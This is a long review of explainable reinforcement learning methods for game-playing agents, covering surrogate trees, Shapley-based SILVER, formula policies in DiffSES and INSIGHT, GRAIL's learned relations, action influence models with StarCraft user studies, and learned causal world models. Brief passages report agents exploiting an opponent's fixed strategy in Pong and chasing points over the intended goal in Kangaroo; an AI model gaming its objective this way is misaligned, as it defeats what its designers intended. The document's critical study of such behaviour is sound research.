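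A similar question applies to the top of the Breakout tree, where all the splits in the first three levels concern the paddle. A player would read them roughly as "if you're moving left, keep moving left, and if you're moving right, keep moving right". Sieusahai and Guzdial find that this agrees with human intuition.

However, the paddle moves left because the agent has just chosen to move left. Agents often repeat an action for several steps, so the paddle's speed predicts the next action well even if the agent is following the ball. Like the brake light in Schulte and Poupart's driving example, the paddle's speed is a consequence of the decision that looks like its cause. To test whether the agent relies on the paddle's speed, one could change the paddle's position in the earlier frames that the agent receives, leave the ball alone, and see whether the agent still moves the same way.

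### SILVER and the borderline states

A tree trained on recorded play learns mostly from common situations. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, from October 2025, focuses instead on borderline states, where the agent might choose either of two actions. SILVER uses Shapley values to look for these states.

The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

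where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set C of the other features, and v(C) is the agent's average output if we know only the features in C. In words, we reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much feature i changes the expected output when its turn comes.

Take the agent from the previous section that moves left if a bullet is coming down on it and otherwise doesn't. Bullets come half the time, and "alien overhead" agrees with "bullet overhead" in 90% of states. Suppose both are present. Knowing nothing, we expect the agent to move left with probability 0.5. Knowing only about the alien raises this to 0.9, and knowing about the bullet raises it to 1. The values are:

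- bullet: ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.3
- alien: ½ [(0.9 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.2

The alien gets two fifths of the credit even though the agent ignores aliens, because SILVER's version of v(C) averages over states that occur together in the agent's own play. Other versions remove these correlations, but they depend on what the agent would do in combinations that may never occur.

SILVER computes a list of Shapley values for each recorded state and groups these lists into as many clusters as there are actions. For every pair of clusters, it picks the state whose list is closest to halfway between the two centres and records which action the agent would take there. It then fits a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to these actions. The study applied this method to DQN, PPO and A2C agents in Ms. Pacman and Road Runner. In Ms. Pacman, the tree fitted to the PPO agent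 slightly outscored the agent itself, while the two regressions did noticeably worse.

Ms. Pacman has nine actions, which make 36 pairs, so each model learns from 36 states. Road Runner has 18 actions, which make 153 pairs and so 153 states. These are very small datasets for describing a policy with 16 input features. The clustering also ignores which actions the agent took, so a cluster needn't correspond to any one action. For the same reason, a state halfway between two clusters needn't be one where the agent rates two actions about equally.

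A more basic flaw of the linear regression is that it treats action numbers as quantities, when they are arbitrary labels. Action 6 isn't halfway between actions 5 and 7 in any useful sense, but the regression predicts a number and rounds it down to get the action. In one example, an output of about 6.37 becomes action 6.

SILVER also doesn't use objects. Its 16 features come from a neural network and have no names, which the study lists as a limitation.

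### A formula that takes over from the network

Formulas can express relations more easily than trees can. For example, a single subtraction gives the difference between the bird's height and the height of the gap's edge. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Sharan and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffSES, which searches for such formulas and then uses them to play.

DiffSES first trains a PPO agent on pixels. Separately, it trains SPACE, the object detector that also appeared in the tests of learned objects, and keeps the 16 objects detected with the highest confidence. Each object has two coordinates and two speeds, which makes 64 numbers per frame. DiffSES then needs one formula per action to turn these numbers into a score for that action.

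It finds the formulas by genetic programming, starting with random formulas built from operations such as addition, multiplication, comparison and square roots. In each of 300 rounds, it keeps the formulas that best reproduce the PPO agent's outputs on 2,000 recorded examples, then makes new ones by changing parts of them or swapping parts between them.

At this point, the formulas only copy the agent. In the last stage, DiffSES replaces the network's score for one action with a formula, while the network keeps scoring the other actions. It then improves the formula based on the reward this mixed agent earns, and repeats the process for each action until formulas have replaced all the network's scores. Genetic programming changes a formula's structure, and gradient descent adjusts its constants in small steps.

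Both parts of this last stage helped. In an ablation, the full method scored 20.2, compared with 12.2 without gradient descent and 6.4 when all the formulas changed at once without help from the network. The full method also scored 20.2 in Pong, where 21 is the maximum, and 792 in Space Invaders. An older method that evolves programs over pixels scored 19.7 in Pong and 714 in Space Invaders.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate what a Pong formula could look like:

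y_ball + v_ball × (x_racket − x_ball) × c

A part of a formula that multiplies the ball's vertical speed by the time it needs to reach the racket would predict where the ball will arrive. This would be a good explanation, but the example is hypothetical. The paper says only that finding such a part would hint at this kind of logic.

One formula that DiffSES really found is for CartPole, where the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. There are no pixels in this version. The force on the cart is

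s₂ + 2s₃ + 3s₄

where, in the game's usual order, s₂ is the cart's speed, s₃ the angle of the pole and s₄ how fast the pole is turning, with positive values to the right. Suppose the cart is standing still. If the pole leans right by 0.1 and is falling further at 0.2, the result is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the cart moves right to get back under the pole. If the pole leans right by 0.1 but is already swinging back at 0.1, the result is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, a slight push to the left. A player would read this as "get under the pole, but ease off once it's coming back".

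Reading the formula also reveals a possible weakness: it omits the cart's position, s₁, so the controller can't react when the cart nears the end of its track. The controller still scored 10,000, more than the PPO and A2C agents, but anyone planning to use it on a shorter track would know to check whether the cart stays on it.

The formulas for video games are much harder to read. Zheng and colleagues found that they tend to become less interpretable as the games get harder or the scores improve. Their detector also makes mistakes that affect what a formula means. In Circus Charlie, it splits a ring of fire into four pieces, and the learned formula uses one of them. This works for playing, but the value labeled as the ring's position is the position of only one piece.

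Separating object detection from the decision can help a policy transfer to a similar game. Zheng and colleagues ran a formula from Adventure Island 3 unchanged in Adventure Island 2, which has a similar style. The formula's score fell from 3,250 to 1,950, while the score of the PPO agent it came from fell from 3,000 to at most 150.

### INSIGHT and its coordinates

In DiffSES, the detector stays fixed while the formulas improve, so a bad detector limits the result. INSIGHT, the system in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses the reward to improve object detection as well. Two large pretrained vision models outline and track the objects in 10,000 frames. A smaller network learns to predict from the screen which objects are present and their sizes and positions.

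Two actors use this network. A neural actor plays the game, explores and learns from the reward through its internal features. The other actor is a formula that receives only the predicted coordinates and learns to copy the neural actor's action probabilities. The network and both actors train together, so the coordinates keep changing while the formula learns. A penalty keeps the formula short by pushing its small weights towards zero.

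In nine Atari games, INSIGHT scored about as well as or better than a neural agent with the same architecture. INSIGHT scored 20.9 to the neural agent's 20.4 in Pong, 1,233 to 1,185 in Space Invaders, and 16,979 to 17,879 in Q*bert. DiffSES and three other earlier systems with readable policies or programs mostly scored far lower than INSIGHT in the games where Luo and colleagues could compare them.

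However, a formula about coordinates is meaningful only to the extent that the coordinates are accurate. Their average error was 1.4% of the screen in Pong. In Space Invaders, it was 10.3%, and 8.1% for the objects that the formula uses. An error of that size can make a bullet that will hit the cannon appear to miss it, or the reverse.

Training on the reward made the coordinates of relevant objects more accurate than a frozen detector's in eight of the nine games, an improvement that Luo and colleagues emphasise. In Breakout, the error for these objects instead rose from 2.5% to 5.4%. This may be because training on reward favours whatever numbers help the agent score, even if they no longer match the objects' positions. A separate part of the training objective penalises wrong coordinates, but training has to balance this penalty against the reward.

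### Reading a Pong policy

INSIGHT's Pong policy has six equations, two for each of the three actions, and one of them has more than 20 terms. The inputs are the coordinates of the ball and both paddles in the last four frames. Heights run from 0 at the top of the screen to 1 at the bottom. One equation for "up" contains the terms

1.6 y₃ − 8.2 y₄

where y₃ is the height of the agent's paddle in the previous frame and y₄ its height now. If the paddle has stayed at 0.5, these terms add up to −3.3. If it has just moved up from 0.5 to 0.4, they add up to about −2.5, which makes "up" more likely. If it has just moved down to 0.6, they add up to −4.1. So this part of the policy amounts to "keep going up if you've just gone up", with a general preference for going up when already near the top.

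This resembles the top of the Breakout tree, but here the formula determines the move, so the paddle's motion is clearly one of the causes.

The ball hardly appears, with weights of 0.15 or less on its coordinates. Luo and colleagues also measured how sensitive the probability of "up" was to each input in one state. The largest sensitivity was 0.049 for the agent's own paddle, compared with 0.021 for the opponent's paddle and 0.0013 for the ball. They suggest that the agent is exploiting the opponent's fixed strategy. If the opponent follows the ball, its position roughly indicates where the ball is. A policy that relies on this could score almost perfectly against that opponent but would fail against one that behaves differently.

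The coordinates in the same state also have a problem. The agent's paddle has a height of 1.0 in three frames and 0.0 in the fourth, as if it had jumped from the bottom of the screen to the top in one step. This jump alone raises the two terms above from −6.6 to 1.6. The agent then moved up. We know exactly how the formula produced that action, but the explanation includes a jump that can't have happened.

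Few people want to read six such equations, so INSIGHT uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to explain them. The prompt contains the rules of the game and the equations. To explain a single decision, it also includes the coordinates and sensitivities. When Luo and colleagues supplied only the equations, the answers were vacuous, such as that the policy is complex. They got better answers by making the model work through the equations in steps and base every conclusion on them.

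The model correctly identified the influential inputs and the ball's motion. But it got the motion of the agent's paddle wrong, probably because of the faulty coordinates. It also stated firmly when the agent moves up, although the direction of the effect was hard to determine from the equations. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how often such mistakes occur. Readers who rely on the text because the equations are too hard would struggle to notice them.

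### Learning what "left of" means

Rules written in words, such as "move right if left of a ladder", are easier to read than sums of coordinates. But the useful definition of "left of" differs between games. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders between platforms, the player counts as left of a ladder only if both are on the same platform. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, the submarine can count as left of a diver even if they are at different heights. Experts used to write these definitions by hand.

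*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to learn the meanings of relations such as "left of" or "close by" during play. For each relation, a small neural network receives the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The rules combine these numbers into action probabilities, so training on the reward can gradually adjust what each relation means.

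A system trained only on reward might swap the meanings of "left" and "right" and still play well. GRAIL therefore has a language model write a rough definition of each relation as a short program. It then compares the learned relation with this definition at 49 × 49 points and adds a penalty for differences. The penalty can fade during training, so that experience in the game has more influence towards the end.

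Shindo and colleagues first tested the rules in simplified games without enemies. In Kangaroo, GRAIL scored up to 3,625, close to the 3,683 of a system with definitions written by experts. It scored at most 1,112 when the language models' definitions were left unchanged, and 1,280 when the relations were learned without the penalty. Many of the learned meanings are sensible. In Skiing, "left of the flag" came to include positions further up the slope, because a skier has to steer before reaching the flag.

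Other relations did not match their names. Some versions of "left of a ladder" were also true near a ladder on a different platform, and "on a ladder" favoured the top platform wherever the ladder was, perhaps because reaching the top earns so much reward. A player who reads "move right if left of a ladder" would misunderstand what the agent does. Shindo and colleagues can detect this by mapping where each relation is true, because each has only two inputs. This is a big advantage over a network that takes the whole screen as input.

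In the full games with enemies, GRAIL isn't fully readable. It mixes the rules with a neural policy:

π = β π_neural + (1 − β) π_rules

Here β ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the situation. In Kangaroo, for example, the neural policy should take over when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close by. In Seaquest, the learned relation "close by an enemy" extended farther horizontally than vertically, which makes sense because enemies swim in from the sides. But the rules don't explain the agent's moves while the neural policy is in control, and people would probably most like an explanation of the dodging.

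The mixed agent can also pursue points at the expense of the goal in the rules. In full Kangaroo, GRAIL had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the top only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for the system with expert definitions. In Seaquest, the system with expert definitions scored highest but never rescued all the divers, while one version of GRAIL did so about once per episode.

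GRAIL also relies on a language model to write the rules and on the OCAtari package to supply the objects. The system itself learns the meaning of the relations and, in the full games, the neural policy and when to use it.

### Copying the agent or replacing it

Luo and colleagues favour policies that are readable from the start, partly because explanations added afterwards, such as saliency maps and filled-in templates, can be subjective and unreliable. A formula that chooses the moves is itself the agent, like a tree trained directly for reward, so there is no need to measure how faithfully it represents another agent.

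But the formula's inputs can differ from what is on the screen, as the jumping paddle shows. Even a readable policy therefore needs to be tested by comparing its coordinates and relations with the true positions in the game. This is easier than testing a surrogate because the right answer is known. Luo and colleagues did part of this test by measuring coordinate errors, although they measured them against the outputs of other vision models rather than the true positions.

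The more serious objection is that a readable policy explains a different agent. The formulas in DiffSES begin as copies of a PPO agent, but Zheng and colleagues found that after tuning, the formulas chose actions in different proportions from the agent and followed a different path from the same starting state. Similar scores also don't imply that two agents act for the same reasons. INSIGHT's formula and a separately trained neural agent both score over 20 in Pong, but their scores don't show whether the neural agent ignores the ball, as the formula does.

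Sieusahai and Guzdial want to explain an existing agent, for example so that its developers can find out what to improve. A surrogate suits this purpose, but the usual measure of agreement treats all frames as equally important. Suppose two surrogates of the same agent are each tested on 1,000 frames. Surrogate A picks a different action from the agent in 100 frames where the choice barely matters, losing 0.01 points of expected reward each time. Surrogate B differs in only 10 frames, but each has a bullet overhead, and it loses 5 points each time. Surrogate B has 99% agreement and surrogate A has 90%, yet B loses 50 times as much reward.

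This may be why high agreement and good play didn't always go together in SILVER's surrogates. Agents that produce action values make a better measure possible. For every frame where the surrogate picks a different action, subtract the agent's value for that action from its value for its own choice, then average over all frames:

average of [Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, surrogate's action)]

This would expose copy B, provided the recordings include frames with bullets overhead. If they don't, someone has to create such frames by editing the game. The measure also relies on the agent's own estimates, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

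Weighting by reward can hide some important errors, though. If an agent does something odd but harmless, a surrogate that gets this wrong loses no points, even though the odd behaviour may be what someone wanted to understand. It would help if researchers published the frames where the surrogate and the agent disagree alongside the percentage, starting with those that lose the most reward. Readers could then see whether the tree fails in random frames or every time a bullet comes down.

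## Action influence models: a hand-drawn causal graph and a study with 120 people

Trees and formulas over objects describe how an agent's choice depends on what is on the screen, but not what the choice leads to. A newcomer can't learn from a rule like "flap if the bird is below the gap" why flapping helps. Madumal and colleagues address this with action influence models, which trace an action's consequences as far as the reward. Several later systems build on their work, and *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) puts it first in its review of causal explanations for agents.

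They tested the method on StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base and an army, and on five simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. None of these is an arcade game. Each model starts from a list of at most 14 named variables, so the method doesn't require finding objects in pixels first.

### One equation for each variable and action

In the structural causal model of Flappy Bird, the flap was one of the variables. An action influence model attaches actions to the arrows of the graph instead. Each arrow belongs to an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that influences it. The bird's speed would have two:

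- if the bird flaps, new speed = +4
- if it does nothing, new speed = old speed − 1

An action influence model adds a set of actions to a structural causal model. The equation F(X.A) gives the effect of action A on variable X, and variables with no outgoing arrows represent the reward.

The StarCraft model has nine variables and four actions, for a simplified version of the game. The agent can build a supply depot, build a barracks, train soldiers or attack. Depots allow a larger army, and barracks train the soldiers. The variables include the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and soldiers. The reward variables are the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. Arrows run from depots and barracks to soldiers, and both belong to the action "train", so the equation is

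soldiers = F(depots, barracks), if the agent trains soldiers

Under the other three actions, depots and barracks have no direct effect on the number of soldiers.

To build such a model, an expert first draws the graph. While the agent trains, a program records every state, action, reward and next state, and fits the equations to random samples of these records. If the agent built a depot in a given step, the program uses that step to update only the equation for that action. After training, a template turns the graph and the current values into sentences.

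The expert has to know what affects what, but not by how much. Madumal and colleagues argue that this is much easier than learning a full model of the game, and that data can confirm or refute the arrows, but they report no direct test of the arrows. The agents are model-free, meaning they learn to act without learning how the game works, and they never use the graph or the equations.

### Answering "why?" and "why not?"

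To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the reward. The chain runs from depots to soldiers to destroyed enemy units and buildings. A long chain could overwhelm the reader, so the program keeps only the first variable, the last variable before the reward, and the reward. This chain has no other steps, so the program keeps all of it.

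Such an answer needs only the graph and the current values. It doesn't use the fitted equations, and it doesn't use the agent's network.

"Why not?" questions require a comparison. In the paper's example, someone asks why the agent didn't build a barracks. The agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers, and it has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. The program constructs a second set of values, meant to describe the conditions under which a barracks would have been the right choice. This set differs only in having 3 depots. The program then discards the values the two sets share, which leaves only the depot counts, 1 and 3. The resulting explanation is that a depot is more desirable because it increases the number of depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

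Keeping only the differences makes the explanation short, and a person would probably answer the same way. But the sentence leaves out both the 1 and the 3, so the reader doesn't learn how many depots would have been enough.

The source of the 3 is also unclear. According to the definition, the program keeps the variables before the alternative action at their current values, then uses the equations to calculate the variables after it. Building a barracks should therefore raise the number of barracks and leave the depots at 1, but the example does the reverse. Madumal and colleagues write that the explanation needs the optimal number of depots at that moment. The equations predict the effects of actions, but the paper doesn't show how to get an optimum from them.

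### The same method in Flappy Bird

The definitions work well for the earlier frame of Flappy Bird, in which the bird is about to drop below the gap. They give explanations that a player could understand immediately. To explain the flap, the program would follow the chain from speed to height to passing the pipe. To explain why the agent flapped instead of doing nothing, it would compare a height of 54 and a pass with a height of 46 and a crash.

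So the method can carry over once a program such as OCAtari lists the objects, but parts of it would need to change. The graph has a fixed set of variables, while bullets and aliens appear and disappear. The StarCraft study also used linear equations, which Madumal and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. A linear equation can't describe passing through a gap, since a bird can be too high as well as too low.

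In arcade games, one can also answer the question more simply by saving the game, forcing the other action and seeing what happens. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts action influence models with methods that run an alternative policy in the environment. Running the alternative in an Atari emulator gives the exact consequences, so fitted equations would add little. The graph could still help to pick out the few differences worth reporting.

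### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues reason that a model is no use to a person if it can't predict what the agent will do next, so they used the equations to make predictions. For each equation, the program calculates how much the variable would change, then predicts the action with the largest change. This assumes that a good agent will choose the action with the most impact.

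The table shows the percentage of correct predictions over 100 episodes after training. The researchers tried three ways of fitting the equations. The last two columns come from the same team's follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which replaces the equations with a decision tree that copies the agent.

| Task | Actions | Linear equations | Tree equations | Neural-network equations | Small copy of agent | Unlimited copy of agent |
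|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 97.4 | 86.0 |
| CartPole | 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| LunarLander | 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| Taxi | 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

StarCraft has the best result, which Madumal and colleagues attribute to the game's clear causal structure. BipedalWalker has the worst, because its agent chooses how strongly to move each joint and the model can't handle such continuous actions. Like Sieusahai and Guzdial, Madumal and colleagues don't compare their results with a baseline that always guesses the agent's most common action.

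The prediction rule is also questionable. In the Flappy Bird frame, flapping changes the speed by 7, from −3 to +4, while doing nothing changes it by 1 and the height by 4. The rule predicts a flap, and with these equations it would do so at every speed the bird can reach. If an agent flaps in one frame out of ten, the rule's accuracy would be 10%, even though the equations are correct. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model is wrong about the game. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), a position paper, attributes the poor predictions to the structural equations, but the prediction rule may be just as responsible.

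### What 120 people learned from the explanations

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and split them into four equal groups. Everyone watched clips from one recorded game of StarCraft II. One group received no explanations. Another received an older type of explanation, which mentions only a relevant variable that the action is likely to increase. The other two groups received causal explanations, one in a short version and the other in a version that broke the actions down in more detail.

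Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five clips and could ask why the agent did or didn't do something. Each answer came with a picture of the relevant part of the graph. Finally, they watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. Half of the new situations resembled earlier ones, and the other half required participants to combine what they had learned from several earlier situations.

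A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned 0. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would get 8 of the 16 points.

| Explanations | Average score | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, short | 10.90 | 68% |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 56% |
| None | 8.53 | 53% |

The short causal explanations beat no explanation by 2.4 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 4.3, p = 0.006) and the older type of explanation by about 2.0 points (confidence interval 0.1 to 3.8, p = 0.034). Each gain is about one more correct prediction out of eight, and the true benefit could be much smaller. The detailed version's lead over the two baselines was not statistically significant.

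Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The short causal version scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the older type for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, but only its rating for sufficient detail differed significantly from that of no explanation. The older explanations were rated slightly lower than no explanation on every question, so they weren't a hard baseline to beat. Participants in the causal group did not give significantly higher ratings for how much the explanations helped them understand the agent, although their predictions were better.

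Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups, whether participants rated their confidence in it or how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. The abstract implies otherwise, since it lists trust among the measures and reports better results on all of them. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, report the result correctly. The average ratings did favour the causal explanations, and a study with 30 people per group could easily miss a small effect. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust might take more interaction to develop, or that the agent wasn't a trustworthy player. If it wasn't, it would have been worrying if the explanations had raised trust.

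A more basic doubt is whether the participants learned about the agent or about StarCraft. On average, they rated their experience with the game at 2 out of 5, and the explanations taught them that depots and barracks lead to soldiers, who destroy the enemy. Anyone who knows this can guess the next move of most sensible players. Self-rated experience didn't correlate with the scores, which is some evidence that knowledge of the game doesn't explain them, although the simplified scenario differed from the normal game. A better test would be to give another group the same graph as a guide to the game, without mentioning the agent, and see whether they predict its moves equally well.

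### Why the move is good and why the agent made it

The main objection to action influence models is that they describe what an expert knows about the game, when they are meant to explain the agent. Nothing in the graph or the equations depends on how the agent decides, so the two Flappy Bird agents from earlier would get identical explanations for the same flap, even though one ignores the gap.

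Suppose a StarCraft agent builds a depot every 50 steps regardless of what is happening. If someone asks why, the program follows the arrows in the causal graph and generates the explanation that more depots help to destroy the enemy. It would generate the same explanation for a pointless tenth depot, because every chain in the graph ends at a reward. The explanations are therefore unsuitable for finding mistakes, since they present each action as a sensible step towards the goal.

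"Why not?" answers are more ambitious because they include claims about the policy, such as that the agent would have preferred a barracks if it had 3 depots. One could test this claim by giving the agent two more depots and watching what it builds, but Madumal and colleagues don't report doing this.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) groups action influence models with other methods that model the game. It has a separate category for methods that identify which features affect the agent's choice.

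In the original paper, Madumal and colleagues say they aim to explain behaviour through knowledge of what actions do, and approximate equations are good enough for that. This aim is reasonable if the agent is known to be competent and the user is learning the game. The follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, largely accepts the objection. It concedes that the equations model the environment instead of the policy, so they show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it.

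### How people explain the agent

Before changing the method, the team studied how people explain such an agent. Thirty participants watched the StarCraft agent and wrote eight explanations each. Researchers then labelled the ideas in all 240 explanations.

People mostly mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, such as the number of barracks. The next most common ideas concerned time, usually an action the agent would take later. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers and attack.

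Psychologists call this an opportunity chain: A enables B, and B causes C. For example, water from a storm freezes overnight, which makes it possible for someone to slip on the ice, and the slip causes an accident. The slip is the direct cause, but the accident couldn't have happened without the storm. The follow-up uses the term "distal action" for the later action that the current one makes possible. The agent can't train soldiers without a barracks, so when it builds one, training soldiers is the distal action.

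The study's design may have exaggerated how naturally people think about future actions. Participants wrote their explanations on the same page where they had just predicted the agent's next action, so they were likely to write about what would come next.

### A tree for the choice and a graph for the goal

The new method trains a decision tree to copy the agent's actions and limits it to as many leaves as there are actions. In CartPole, which has two actions, the tree is a single yes-or-no question, yet it predicts 97% of the agent's moves. A tree with no limit on leaves was only slightly more accurate in most tasks and clearly less accurate in StarCraft. The small tree was more accurate than the equations in all six tasks, though only narrowly in LunarLander.

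To explain an action, the program looks up the conditions that the tree tested on the path to that action. It then keeps only the variables on the hand-drawn graph's chain from the action to the reward. In one StarCraft example, the tree's output was to build a depot because there were 4 soldiers and 1 barracks. Only the soldiers are on the depot's chain, so the explanation includes the soldiers and the goal but not the barracks.

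The follow-up justifies filtering out such variables by calling them causally irrelevant. The number of barracks doesn't affect what the depot will do, but the tree used it in choosing to build the depot. If the tree is a good copy of the agent, the filter has therefore removed one of the agent's reasons. Filtering would make an agent that built depots for a silly reason look more sensible, which is the problem the tree was meant to solve.

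For "why not?" questions, the program moves a value just past one of the tree's thresholds until the predicted action changes. In another example, the tree predicts a depot when there are 3 barracks, but a barracks when there are 1.99. This amounts to saying that the agent already had enough barracks, and unlike in the earlier depot example, the number clearly comes from a threshold in the tree. The explanation still describes the tree, which is a copy of the agent and may split on the wrong feature, as the tree in Represent and Mimic can.

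A recurrent neural network predicts the distal action from the recent sequence of states and actions. The resulting explanation might be that the agent trains a soldier to enable an attack, because it has fewer soldiers than the optimal 18. "Enable" is too strong, since the network learns which action tends to come next, not which would be impossible without the current one. The graph reduces this problem because the program mentions a distal action only if it lies on the current action's chain.

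### A second study, with 90 people

The team compared the distal explanations with the original causal explanations and with no explanations. Each of the 90 participants saw three scenarios built with StarCraft II, each under a different condition, and answered four questions per scenario. The agent destroyed an enemy base in one scenario, rescued a missing unit in another, and worked with the participant to construct a series of buildings in the third. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

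| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy base | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Building together | 46 | 50 | 81 |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the building task. Most of the ratings followed the same pattern. In the building task, about 40% of the ratings for distal explanations were the highest possible, compared with about 20% for causal explanations.

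Participants in the building task also answered a different question. They chose their own next action, and the right answer was the one that best supported the agent. In this setting, an explanation that mentions which action the current one enables is close to an instruction. The large gain shows that distal explanations can help people work with an agent, but it is weaker evidence that they understood how the agent decides.

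The study also tested the original explanations again. In the enemy-base scenario, which resembles the first study, they again raised the share of correct predictions by 15 percentage points. The gain was significant when the researchers treated every answer as independent (p = 0.019), but not quite significant when they compared participants' scores (p = 0.056). The gains in the other two scenarios were smaller and not significant.

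### Who draws the graph

Both methods need someone who knows the game well enough to draw the graph. The team drew every graph by hand and acknowledges that this may be infeasible in larger domains. Mistakes in the graph are also harder to notice in the newer method, because the predictions come from the tree. An accuracy of 97% therefore doesn't measure whether the graph is correct, and a missing arrow could remove a real reason from every explanation unnoticed.

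Later systems learn the causal graph from data instead, including those in *A Bayesian Network Approach to Explainable Reinforcement Learning with Distal Information* (Milani, Moll and colleagues, 2023), *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) and *CausalXRL* (2026).

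## Causal graphs learned from play: the causal world model and CausalXRL

An expert on the game draws the arrows in an action influence model. Two later systems learn them from recordings of play instead. The causal world model, which Yu, Ruan and Xing describe in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learns how each action affects the game. CausalXRL, which Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, estimates how features of the game, such as the number of soldiers on each side, affect each other while a trained agent plays.

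### Testing for each arrow

The causal world model divides each step of the game into inputs and outputs. The inputs are the agent's action and the current value of every variable. The outputs are the variables' values at the next step, plus outcomes such as a crash. Arrows can only run from an input to an output, so the program just has to determine whether each input-output pair has an arrow.

Correlation alone would produce too many arrows. A good Flappy Bird agent steers towards the gap, so in recordings of its play the gap's height predicts the bird's next height. But the game calculates the next height from the bird's current height, its speed and whether it flaps. If we know these three, the gap tells us nothing more. The program therefore draws an arrow from input uᵢ to output vⱼ only if

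P(vⱼ | all inputs) ≠ P(vⱼ | all inputs except uᵢ)

A statistical test on the recorded steps is used to determine whether the two sides differ. Yu and colleagues prove that this rule finds the correct arrows if the outputs are independent of each other given the inputs and no real effect is hidden in the recordings by coincidence. Under these assumptions, the arrows do not depend on which policy produced the recordings.

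The threshold for the test ranged from 0.05 to 0.4, depending on the task. If it works like an ordinary significance level, a threshold of 0.15 would put an arrow between the variables in about 15% of unconnected pairs.

### One equation, different weights for each action

Next, a neural network learns to predict each output from its parents, the inputs with an arrow to it. The network turns every parent into a list of numbers, adds the lists up with different weights, and converts the sum into a probability distribution for the output. The weight of parent i, if it is a variable of the game, is

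αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σ exp(kₘ · q))

Here kᵢ is a list of numbers the network learns for that variable, q is a list it computes from the action, and the sum covers all such parents. The action gets the remaining weight. Suppose the agent trains soldiers, and k · q is 2 for the number of barracks and 0 for the amount of money. The number of barracks then gets a weight of about 0.79, while money and the action get about 0.11 each.

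The weights depend only on the action, so the program can turn one graph into an action influence model. For each action, it keeps only the arrows whose weights exceed a threshold.

This keeps explanations short, but the weights are the same in every state. In StarCraft II, supply depots limit the size of the army, and a fixed weight can't express that this matters only when the army is close to the limit. A weight also doesn't measure the size of an effect, because the list of numbers it multiplies may barely change when the variable does.

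### Why the agent built supply depots

The paper's best example comes from Build-Marine, a small StarCraft II task in which the agent has 15 minutes to train as many marines (soldiers) as possible and gets a reward of 1 for each. The game's software supplies hundreds of variables. Yu and colleagues cut these to six: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the money, and the time.

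To explain an action, the program looks at the steps that followed it, or simulates them using the model and the agent's policy. It draws the arrows that apply to the action taken at each step, then highlights every path that leads to a reward. The result is a causal chain. Yu and colleagues show this one for the decision to build supply depots:

| Step | Marines | Barracks | Depots | Money | What the agent builds next |
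|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 505 | supply depots |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 330 | barracks |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 465 | barracks |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 11 | 430 | marines |

At step 4 there are six marines, which earn a reward of 6. The short version of the explanation is that the agent built depots because this would eventually raise the number of marines from 0 to 6.

Yu and colleagues interpret the chain as showing that the agent was acting to unlock barracks and get enough supplies for marines. But the game requires only one depot before it allows barracks, and the agent already had seven, so unlocking barracks can't have been the reason. Seven depots may well have been enough to supply six marines too.

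The chain shows one way depots can affect marines, but not whether these four depots made a difference. One could test that by simulating the same steps with a different first action and counting the marines. The paper defines this kind of comparison for "why not?" questions but doesn't work through an example.

### Arrows that are missing

The graph for Build-Marine has no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the minerals that serve as money. Yu and colleagues suggest that the agent hadn't tried building extra workers often enough for the test to detect the effect.

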